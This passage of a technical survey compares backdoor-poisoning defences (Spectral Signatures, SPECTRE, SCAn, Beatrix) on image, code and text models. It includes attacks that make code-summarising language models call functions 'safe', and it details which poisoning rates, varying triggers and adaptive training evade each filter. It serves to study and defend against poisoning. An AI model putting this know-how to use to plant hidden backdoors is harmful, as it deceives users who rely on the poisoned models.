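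The filter did worst on the bird attack with 250 poisoned images. If it removed 375 images, as the rule specifies, 193 of them were poisoned and 182 were ordinary birds. The 57 poisoned images it missed made up about 0.1% of the whole training set, too few to implant this backdoor in the new network, since even all 250 had implanted it only partially. The runs with the lowest attack success before filtering generally had the most poisoned images left afterward, which fits the argument that the network separates poisoned samples because it has learned to rely on the trigger.

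A few dozen leftover poisoned images are not always safe, however. The patch that Tajalli and colleagues tested reached 100% attack success with 150 poisoned images in the same dataset.

A class that contains very different images should be harder to filter because σ² is larger. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and added cars labelled as pets. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and the attack then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. When they labelled marked pets as cars instead, up to six poisoned images remained, and the attack succeeded at most 0.25% of the time.

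### What the filter costs

The method removes the same share of images from every class, without testing whether the class is poisoned. With 500 poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. At least 7,000 of these are clean, which is 14% of the clean training data.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) point out in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* that the 2018 evaluation assumed the defender knew the target class. It's unclear whether Tran and colleagues filtered only that class. If they did, the stable accuracy of 92% to 93% does not show what happens when a defender has to filter all ten classes.

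The clean images that the filter removes are the ones that differ most from their class along its main direction of variation, such as birds photographed in an unusual setting. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples, so removing these images may hurt the model more than removing the same number at random.

The defender must also choose ε without knowing how much poison there is. Suppose they guess that a class has 250 poisoned images when it has 500. The filter removes 375 images, so at least 125 poisoned ones remain even if the ranking is perfect. Guessing too high leaves less poison but removes more clean data from every class. If the dataset has no poison, the filter removes only clean data.

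### Source code, where one direction was not enough

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to models that read a function and predict its name. Their triggers were short pieces of code that never run. A predicted name is a sequence of words and not one of ten labels, so they could not sort the samples by class and ranked the whole dataset at once. They also found that the top direction alone often missed the poison. They replaced the score with

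$$s(x_i) = \big\|(R(x_i)-\hat R)V^\top\big\|_2,$$

where the rows of $V$ are the top $k$ singular vectors. With $k = 1$ this gives the original ranking. They chose $k = 10$ as a compromise between detection and computing time, and suggest that triggers which alter the structure of a program show up in several directions at once.

The choice of representation mattered as much as $k$. In one attack, 5% of the Java data carried the same trigger, and the attacker wanted the model to output one fixed name. For a model that reads code as a plain sequence of symbols, the output of the encoder, the part that turns the input into a vector, exposed all the poison. For a model that reads the program's syntax tree, the encoder output exposed only 17.6% of the poison, while the vectors the model uses to choose each word of the name exposed 96.9%. Filtering the data with those vectors and retraining reduced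 attack success from 97.4% to 2.2%.

Removing most of the poisoned samples did not always remove the backdoor. With a trigger that varied from sample to sample, the filter removed 96.0% of the poison from the syntax-tree model's data, but the retrained model still output the attacker's chosen name 31.6% of the time. The remaining 4% of the poison was roughly a thousand samples in a dataset of about half a million functions.

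Later studies of code models usually used ten directions and removed a share of samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this setting was a good one. The models in the study wrote one-sentence summaries of Python functions, and the attacker wanted them to output a fixed sentence saying that the function was safe. The study covered nine scenarios, combining three types of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole set. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time in all nine.

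For each scenario they tried 28 versions of the filter, varying the number of directions (from 1 to 50), the code model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The table compares attack success after filtering with the usual setting and with the best alternative.

| Type of trigger | 1% poisoned, usual / best | 5% poisoned, usual / best | 10% poisoned, usual / best |
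|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Code varied at random | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Le and colleagues count the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points across those six. Attack success differed in only five of them. In the other, both settings stopped the attack, and only the quality of the summaries differed.

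These percentages are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results. Le and colleagues also ran the filter on the test inputs, and counted an attack as successful only if the triggered input passed the filter and the model then produced the attacker's sentence. A rate of 0% can therefore mean that the filter caught the inputs, even if the model still had the backdoor.

The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. At 1% poison, filters with 15 or more directions mostly reduced attack success to zero, while filters with fewer than ten mostly left it at 100%. At 5%, three directions worked well, and at 10%, two gave the lowest average attack success, though it was still above 70%. The covariance formula suggests this is because rare poison adds little variance, so its direction may rank well below the top and a filter needs many directions to include it. When poison is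 more common, it would dominate the top direction, and further directions would mostly add the natural variation of clean code to the score.

Le and colleagues chose the best setting for each scenario after seeing the results, which a defender could not do. Some of the improvement at 5% poisoning may also come from removing more data, because the usual rule removes 7.5% at that rate and the alternatives removed 10% or 15%. They suggest that a defender could get a clue to the poisoning rate if the test data contain the same poison, because a backdoored model will reproduce the attacker's sentence exactly and score suspiciously well. At 10% poisoning, the summary quality score rose from 17.7 to about 26.

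Some measures let researchers compare filters without retraining a model for each one. The share of poisoned samples a filter finds, which earlier studies used, correlated only weakly with attack success (rank correlation 0.31). The share of the remaining data that is clean correlated more strongly (0.76). Computing either share requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so these measures help researchers more than defenders.

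A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, partly supported using more directions when 1% of the data is poisoned. Going from 10 to 50 directions halved attack success for two types of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. Attack success stayed at 100% for the trigger that used the same code every time.

Spectral Signatures depends heavily on a trigger for the network to amplify, and it does much worse when the poison has none. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure programs in a small training set with insecure ones that did the same job, and left the task descriptions unchanged. This attack is not a backdoor in the sense used here. Across three models and poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, the method's best F1 score was 0.34. On clean data, it flagged about 10% of the samples. Semgrep,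 a tool that searches code for known security flaws without using a neural network, reached an F1 score of 0.70 at the 20% rate.

### Combining the scores with clustering

In 2026, Tamang applied a combination of Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering to CIFAR-10 and to a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not. The attacker added a white square to some pneumonia X-rays and labelled them as normal. There were five training runs at each poisoning rate (1%, 5% and 10% of the whole set). The attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on the X-rays.

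Tamang replaced each spectral score with its percentile within the class, $\hat s_i$, which runs from 0 to 1. The clustering flag $f_i$ is 1 for samples in a suspiciously small group and 0 for the rest. The combined score is

$$g_i = \tfrac12\hat s_i + \tfrac12 f_i.$$

The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The percentiles limit the AUROC the spectral score can reach, because every class, including those with no poison, has samples near the top of its own ranking. Some clean samples therefore score as high as the poisoned ones even if the ranking inside the target class is perfect. The "ceiling" column shows the highest AUROC possible under this limit, calculated from the class sizes.

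| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Spectral AUROC | Ceiling | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.545 |

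On the X-rays, the spectral score came close to its maximum at every poisoning rate. It ranked the poisoned samples almost perfectly within the target class and fell short only because it does not identify which class is the target. Most of the improvement came from the clustering flag, which identifies that class.

Tamang did not show that combining clustering with spectral scores works better than clustering alone, which already found at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays. In one run, clustering flagged all 235 poisoned images and no clean ones. A stricter rule, which also required an image's spectral score to be in the top tenth of its class, found only 145 of them, because the class had 1,449 images and its top tenth could include no more than 145.

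At the 10% rate on CIFAR-10, where clustering flagged nothing, the combined score was half the spectral percentile, and the spectral ranking was close to chance. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but the derivation suggests a likely cause. With half the target class poisoned, ε = 1/2 and the class mean lies midway between the two groups. Clean and poisoned samples are then equally far from it on opposite sides, so squaring the projection gives them similar scores. Tran and colleagues' proof requires ε < 1/2, which excludes this case. The unsquared projection might still have separated the two groups, but the defender would have needed another way to tell which one to delete.

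## SPECTRE, which finds small amounts of poison by robust whitening

An attacker can plant a working backdoor with too little poison for Spectral Signatures to find. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that changes a single pixel. They added the trigger to pictures of trucks, labelled them as deer, and mixed them with the 5,000 genuine deer pictures. With 125 altered trucks, which made up 2.4% of the class and 0.25% of the whole set, the attack success rate was 63%. Filtering by the top principal direction failed when there were between 64 and 256 poisoned images. With 125, the filter removed about 187 deer and no trucks, and the attack success rate rose to 83% after retraining. Hayase and colleagues trained one network per setting, so some of that rise may be due to chance.

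### Why the top direction can miss the poison

Suppose the representations in a class have two coordinates, and the clean samples have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisoned samples make up 5% of the class and differ from the clean ones only in being shifted up by 5 units. By the covariance formula for Spectral Signatures, the shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.2, to the vertical variance, which rises to about 2.2. This is still far below 100, so the principal direction remains horizontal. Clean and poisoned samples have the same distribution in that direction, so the filter removes the samples farthest to the left or right, whether or not they are poisoned.

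The poison is still easy to see on the vertical axis, where it lies five clean standard deviations from the clean mean. Whitening with the clean covariance divides each coordinate by its clean standard deviation, which is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. This changes the variances to 1 and 2.2, so the principal direction is now vertical and separates the poison from the clean data.

The defender doesn't know the clean covariance, though, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class doesn't work. It divides the vertical coordinate by √2.2, or about 1.5, which makes both variances exactly 1, so no direction stands out. SPECTRE therefore has to estimate the clean covariance from data that contain poison.

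### The algorithm

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record every sample's representation at a middle layer.
2. Take the samples of the suspected target class, subtract their mean and keep only the top k principal directions.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean samples with a method that tolerates a share ε of poison.
4. Whiten the whole class with these estimates.
5. Give each sample a quantum entropy score, explained below.
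6. Remove the highest-scoring samples, one and a half times as many as the estimated number of poisoned ones.
7. Train a new network on the remaining data.

Step 3 comes from robust statistics. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) estimates a mean by repeated filtering. The method finds the direction in which the samples vary most. If the variance in that direction is larger than clean data should produce, the method discards the samples that lie too far out along it and starts again.

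That test requires knowing the covariance of the clean data, which they estimate using fourth powers of the data. If the clean data are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve in every direction, their covariance also determines how much the squares and products of the coordinates should vary. When some combination of squares and products varies more than expected, the filter discards the samples for which that combination is most extreme and repeats the test.

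In the two-dimensional example, a Gaussian with a vertical variance of 2.2 would have squared vertical coordinates with a variance of about 9.6. With coordinates measured from the class mean, the actual variance of the squares is about 31, because a few samples lie far out. The horizontal coordinate shows no such excess, so the test can pick out the vertical axis even when the clean covariance is unknown. SPECTRE runs the test on differences between pairs of samples so that the unknown mean cancels out. In the example, this reduces the variance of the squares from about three times the Gaussian value to about twice.

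### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, the defender could score each sample by its squared length or by its squared projection onto the top direction. The quantum entropy score lies between the two. If $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened representation of sample $i$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the average of $\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top$ over the class, the score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)},\qquad Q_\alpha=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right),$$

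where $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the largest variance in any direction. The matrix $Q_\alpha$ gives each principal direction a weight. A direction with variance 1, as clean data should have, gets a weight of 1, and the top direction gets $e^\alpha$. With α = 4, the top direction counts about 55 times as much as an ordinary one, and a direction with half its excess variance counts about 7 times as much. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows towards infinity, only the top direction counts.

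Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced the score in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They wanted to catch several kinds of outliers at once, since the top direction may reveal only one. The weights solve an optimisation problem that rewards both high variance and spreading the weight over many directions. The measure of spread is an entropy that physicists also use for quantum states, hence the name. Dong and colleagues found that α = 4 worked well as a rule of thumb. In their test on CIFAR-10 pictures with dead pixels, they computed the whitening from about 5,000 fresh images. SPECTRE's robust estimate removes the need for such trusted data.

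Hayase and colleagues compared values of α on three attacks. The attacks with two or three trigger pixels leave a weaker trace than the single-pixel attack. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering.

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
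| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 500 poisoned images, the poisoned samples varied in many directions after whitening. The top direction was 36 degrees away from the line joining the clean and poisoned means, so it separated the two groups badly, while length worked well. With 62 poisoned images, the trace of the poison was confined to one direction, and length hid it by adding in all the others. The researchers used α = 4 in every other experiment. In the paper's main results, 13 images are left for the two-pixel attack, not 30, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

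### Choosing k and finding the target class

The number of directions k matters more than α. If k is too small, the direction that separates the poison may be missing. If k is too large, the data include directions in which clean samples have many extreme values, which mislead the robust estimate. In one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE needed a k of 55 or less and could fail completely at k = 60. In a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, it needed a k of at least 85.

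The defender can't see which k removes the most poison, so Hayase and colleagues choose the k that gives the highest average quantum entropy score. For each k, they run the filter, compute the covariance of the samples that remain, whiten the whole class with it and average the scores. If the filter has caught the poison, the covariance is nearly clean, and the poisoned samples get very high scores that raise the average. Over a range of attacks, this method removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. The best possible k for each attack would have removed 98.6% and 90.3%. In the worst case, fixing k at 20 removed none of the poison, and fixing it at 100 removed 4%.

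The defender can use the same average to identify the target class, by running the search on every class and picking the one with the highest value. This found the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. It also saves clean data, because the filter then removes samples from only one class instead of all ten. However, because the procedure always selects exactly one class, it would remove clean samples from a dataset with no poison and would leave a second target class unfiltered.

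### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows selected results. The periodic trigger is a set of faint stripes over the whole image. The columns headed "removed" count poisoned images only.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Spectral Signatures: removed | Success after | SPECTRE: removed | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
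| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 62 | 74.4% | 0 | 76.4% | 62 | 0.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. Activation Clustering also did badly, leaving attack success at 82% or more in the one-pixel tests with at least 125 poisoned images. In the comparison, it had the advantage of an oracle that identified which of its two groups held more poison, but it could remove only as many images as the other methods, chosen at random from that group.

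SPECTRE also found clean-label poison. In one such attack, 62 poisoned images, or 0.12% of the whole training set, gave an attack success rate of 85.6%. Spectral Signatures removed none of them, clustering removed five and SPECTRE removed all 62. When only 15 images were poisoned, SPECTRE found none of them in any attack, but those backdoors worked at most 1.8% of the time.

The conference abstract of *SPECTRE* states that the method completely removes backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but an appendix lists exceptions. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of source and target classes. SPECTRE always removed at least 94% of the poison when the trigger was one pixel, but it sometimes failed when the trigger was three pixels. When 125 altered dog images were labelled "cat", it removed only one, and the attack success rate rose from 53% to 67%.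 When 500 altered aeroplane images were labelled "truck", it removed 374, and the remaining 126 still gave an attack success rate of 58%. The suspected cause is that clean and poisoned representations had already merged before the layer that SPECTRE examines.

### Why the covariance must be robust

To see what each step contributes, Hayase and colleagues ran the method without whitening, with whitening by the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and with whitening by the robust estimate. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

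| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Robust estimation made little difference for the clean-label attack in the table, but it was essential for the others.

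In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove that the simpler versions can fail completely. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with many clients, and the paper's defense filters clients by their average representations. The proof uses a case much like the two-dimensional example. Clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poison lies at a single point along that direction.

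Without whitening, the top direction can be almost perpendicular to the poison. The poisoned points then project into the middle of the clean ones, so the filter removes only clean points and the share of poison rises. Whitening with the contaminated covariance makes the variance 1 in every direction, including the narrow one, because that covariance includes the variance added by the poison. The top direction is then arbitrary and separates the groups no better than a random direction would.

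This argument applies to a filter that uses only the top direction. Ordinary whitening removes the excess variance but leaves the poisoned samples off-centre, which may be why it still caught 51 of 125 images in the one-pixel test. In the two-dimensional example, the poison would lie about 3.2 units from the class mean after ordinary whitening, which adds about 10 to its squared length. With 50 directions, clean samples have squared lengths of about 50, give or take 10, so an extra 10 is noticeable on average but too small to identify most poisoned samples.

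With robust whitening, Wang and colleagues can guarantee that the filter works if the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian, the poison is less spread out than the clean data, and the two means are far enough apart. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the means and $\Sigma_c$ the clean covariance, the condition is

$$\lVert\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert \ge c\,\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi},$$

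where $\xi<1$ measures the spread of the poison and $c$ is a constant that the proof does not specify. The left side is the gap measured in clean standard deviations. When the poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.5%, the required gap grows by a factor of about 1.3. The condition for Spectral Signatures, which assumes much less about the shape of the data, grows by a factor of 3.2. But the number of samples required by the new guarantee grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$, or about a thousandfold over the same range.

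Even a good filter may not be enough if training never stops. In the federated experiments, a few malicious clients got past SPECTRE in each round, and their effect built up. With 3% of clients malicious, attack success approached 100% over 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten characters. On CIFAR-10, with 15% malicious, it reached 76% over 1,200 rounds. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.4% by adding a second model, trained only briefly on filtered data, to check every input that the main model assigned to the target class.

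### What SPECTRE assumes

The robust estimate needs many samples per class. The guarantee from Diakonikolas and colleagues requires a sample count proportional to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. At 5% poison, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is nearly 7 billion samples for the 4,096 dimensions of the CIFAR-10 representations, 4 million for 100 dimensions and 160,000 for 20. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so the guarantee doesn't cover any of the reported successes.

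Robust covariance estimation can work better in practice than the theory guarantees. On artificial Gaussian data with 5% corruption, Diakonikolas and colleagues estimated a covariance in 100 dimensions from 20,000 samples almost as accurately as if they had known which samples were corrupted. SPECTRE tries up to 100 dimensions with about 5,000 samples. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on backdoored distilled datasets, which are small sets of synthetic images that stand in for a much larger training set. SPECTRE couldn't separate clean from poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, even when given the target class, and its results on other datasets were inconsistent. Having too few samples may partly explain these results.

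As with Spectral Signatures, the defender must also supply ε, and the experiments used the true number of poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues did vary how many samples they removed at the end, and found that removing more samples than were poisoned caught little additional poison.

The robust estimator also uses ε. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) explain that the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if the bound on ε is too low and is less accurate if the bound is too high. They therefore run the estimator with a series of bounds and keep the result for the lowest bound that agrees, within the expected error, with the results for all the higher ones. The error is then at most about three times what it would have been with the true ε. This could help estimate the covariance if there are enough samples for the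 expected errors to hold, but the defender would still not know how many samples to delete.

Finally, the clean samples have to be close to Gaussian, because the filter treats departures from that shape as corruption. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added noise to the genetic records of 1,387 Europeans, their filter removed most of the noise but also some of the real records, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four. SPECTRE could likewise remove clean deer pictures of a rare kind.

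Jain and colleagues show that no method can avoid this problem in general if both the spread of the clean data and the amount of corruption are unknown. Suppose nine tenths of the values in a dataset are zero and the rest are all the same large number. The large values could be genuine, or they could be corruption added to clean data that are all zero. The dataset is identical in both cases, so no method can tell them apart from the data alone.

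## SCAn, Beatrix and FLARE, which use other statistics, other layers and sometimes trusted data

A small set of trusted examples helps with the problem Jain and colleagues describe, because it lets the defender measure how much clean data vary. SCAn and Beatrix use trusted data this way, while FLARE uses none and instead collects evidence from many layers of the network.

### SCAn: one identity per class, the same variation in all

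In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first tested how much of a poisoned sample's representation comes from the trigger. They put a trigger on 200 images of German road signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trained network assigned that label to 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes and to 98.7% of triggered images that belonged to none of the classes. The trigger largely determined the representation by itself, which would explain why the representations of such samples differ from those of clean ones.

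A source-specific backdoor is different, because its trigger works only on inputs from one class. The network has to respond to the sign as well as the trigger, and Tang and colleagues found that clean and poisoned representations then overlapped along the top two principal directions. They responded by looking beyond the suspect class. Their method, SCAn, models each representation as

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

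where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is the variation of the individual sample. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, so that a smile changes the representation in much the same way whoever is smiling.

This assumption makes a small clean set useful. One per cent of the German training set is about nine images per sign, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for one sign. If all signs share the same variation, the defender can pool the images and estimate one matrix, $S_\varepsilon$, for all of them. The estimation alternates between computing the identities from the current covariances and updating the covariances.

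SCAn next examines each class of the suspect data. It fits one mean, $\mu_t$, to the whole class. It also divides the class into two groups, starting from a random split and repeatedly moving each sample to the group with the nearer mean. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the two descriptions fit:

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_j)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\Big],$$

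where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the group that contains $r$. Each term is a squared distance in units of clean variation, so $J_t$ measures how much closer the samples are to their means when there are two groups.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, show that for $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ poisoned samples this comes to

$$J_t=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two means in those units. K-means maximises the same expression with ordinary distances, so SCAn is close to two-way clustering after whitening with a trusted covariance.

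The two-dimensional example used for SPECTRE shows the difference. The clean samples have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, and 5% of all samples are poisoned and shifted up by 5. With 1,000 samples, ordinary k-means gains about 63,700 by splitting the class into left and right halves and only 1,190 by separating the poison. In units of clean variation, the left–right split gains only about 640, while separating the poison still gains 1,190 and is therefore the better choice. If only 1% of the samples were poisoned, separating them would gain about 250, and SCAn would split the class arbitrarily instead.

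A clean class therefore also has a $J$ well above zero, and the defender has to compare classes. The anomaly index is

$$J_t^*=\frac{|J_t-\tilde J|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}},$$

where $\tilde J$ is the median over all classes and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from $\tilde J$. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. SCAn flags a class if its index exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4. If five classes have $J$ values of 630, 635, 640, 645 and 1,190, the median is 640 and the MAD is 5. The last class has an index of 74, and none of the others exceeds 1.4. Because $J$ also grows with the number of samples, a very large clean class might stand out too.

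### How well SCAn works

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors on German road signs and 320 on CIFAR-10. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 95% of the target classes. Activation Clustering then wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean road-sign classes and 21.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes. SCAn, given 1,000 clean images, wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean road-sign classes and none of the clean CIFAR-10 classes. Neither method raised false alarms on ordinary backdoors at the same 95% detection rate.

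SCAn also found source-specific backdoors in ImageNet and in MegaFace, a dataset of faces from about 650,000 people. In MegaFace, clean classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person had higher indices than other clean classes, so natural subgroups can evidently raise the index somewhat. Their indices were still well below those of poisoned classes.

With a single trigger, clean data equal to 0.3% of the training set were enough to distinguish the target class. The method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. Several triggers, each with its own target class, require more clean data because they raise the index of several classes at once. Tang and colleagues say that clean data equal to 1% of the training set are enough for up to eight triggers, but their test began to miss target classes at eight. On the road signs, 18% was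 enough to find 21 target classes among the 43 classes. If more than half the classes are targets, the median itself comes from a target class and the index no longer works.

*SCR* later tested SCAn on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with less favourable results. SCAn identified the target class in only five, and in those it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples without removing any clean ones. It succeeded on all four attacks that poisoned 5% of the whole set, but on only one of the eight that poisoned 1% or 2%. The formula for $J$ predicts this pattern, since less poison gives a smaller product $n_1n_2$.

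One of the seven failures was on the source-specific attack, which used 1,000 poisoned images, the same number Tang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. *SCR* used a different network and 300 clean images instead of 1,000, and either change could explain the result.

### Beatrix: which channels are active together

Some attacks give each input its own trigger, which works only on that input. Abbasi and colleagues warn that such triggers may leave no strong cluster or principal direction. Ma and colleagues argue that these triggers also undermine SCAn, because the mean representations of clean and poisoned inputs move closer together and the representations aren't Gaussian. In their test, about 60% of individual features weren't Gaussian.

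Beatrix looks at how channels behave together. If $v$ is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, the Gram matrix is

$$G=vv^\top,\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_k v_{ik}v_{jk}.$$

An entry off the diagonal is large when two channels are active at the same positions. Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions:

| | Channel A | Channel B | Averages | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
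| Clean image | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 and 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}8&8\\8&8\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Triggered image | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 and 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}$ |

Each channel has the same average and the same total energy (the diagonal entry) in both images. Only the off-diagonal entry changes, because the channels have stopped firing together. A detector that compares channel averages would miss this change.

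Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers $p$ and computes

$$G^p=\big(v^p(v^p)^\top\big)^{1/p},$$

with each power and root applied to single entries. This gives more weight to strong activations. If two channels both have activations of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last position contributes 9 of the total of 12 when $p=1$. When $p=4$, it contributes over 99.9% of the sum before the root. In Ma and colleagues' tests, using powers above four barely improved detection.

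With 512 channels and four powers, there are about 525,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate a covariance matrix from a few clean images, so Beatrix treats each entry separately. For each class, it computes the entry's median and median absolute deviation (MAD) over the clean images and accepts any value within ten MADs of the median. A value outside this range adds to the input's score in proportion to how far outside it lies, and the score is the average over all entries.

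Suppose the off-diagonal entry in the example has a median of 8 and a MAD of 0.2 on clean images, so the accepted range is 6 to 10. The triggered image's value of 0 is 6 below the range, and Beatrix divides this distance by the lower limit, also 6, to get 1. The two diagonal entries are normal, so the score is 1/3. The defender sets the threshold by scoring held-out clean images, for example so that 95% of them score below it.

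To find the target class, Beatrix collects inputs over time and compares the flagged and unflagged ones in each class. It uses a kernel test, which can detect differences in the shape of two distributions as well as in their means. It then uses the test statistic to compute the same kind of anomaly index as SCAn, with the same threshold.

### How well Beatrix works

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on CIFAR-10, German road signs, the faces of 100 people and 100 classes of ImageNet. They used 30 clean images per class. The triggers varied by input, and the attack success rates were at least 98.5%. The table gives F1 scores on the two datasets they used for comparisons. "Classes" means finding the target class, and "inputs" means recognising single triggered test images.

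| Trigger and task | Dataset | Activation Clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger, classes | Road signs | 92.5% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Same trigger, classes | CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Varying trigger, classes | Road signs | 11.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |
| Varying trigger, classes | CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |
| Varying trigger, inputs | Road signs | – | 75.3% | 99.8% |
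| Varying trigger, inputs | CIFAR-10 | – | 33.0% | 97.2% |

The three methods perform similarly when every poisoned sample has the same trigger, so Beatrix's advantage is mainly on triggers that vary between samples. For these varying triggers, the CIFAR-10 score for identifying target classes is based on only ten backdoored networks. Beatrix found all ten target classes and raised two false alarms.

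The robust statistics account for part of this. Using means and variances instead of medians and median absolute deviations reduced the CIFAR-10 class score from 90.9% to 62.5%. Replacing the kernel test with a distance between means reduced it to 15.4%.

Beatrix could identify the target class with eight clean images per class, and it still worked when five of the 30 supposedly clean images were poisoned. It did less well on speech and text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, it caught 77.5% of triggered speech recordings. On comments labelled toxic or harmless, it caught 89.8% of inputs with one kind of trigger and 75.2% with another.

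Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and tries to evade Beatrix. In the strongest version of the attack that still worked, Beatrix caught only 14.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 inputs with 1% false alarms, but the network's clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which a customer would notice. A milder version is more worrying because it reduced detection to 51.7% while clean accuracy was 89.8% and the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time.

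Newer tests revealed weaknesses in Beatrix even without such an attacker. In *SCR*, Beatrix detected 81% of the poisoned samples in CIFAR-10 on average, but only 62% for a simple fixed patch at a 1% poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average was 37%. *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a clean-label attack, plotted the Gram features of its poisoned CIFAR-10 samples, and they largely overlapped with those of clean samples in the target class.

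### The best layer depends on the attack

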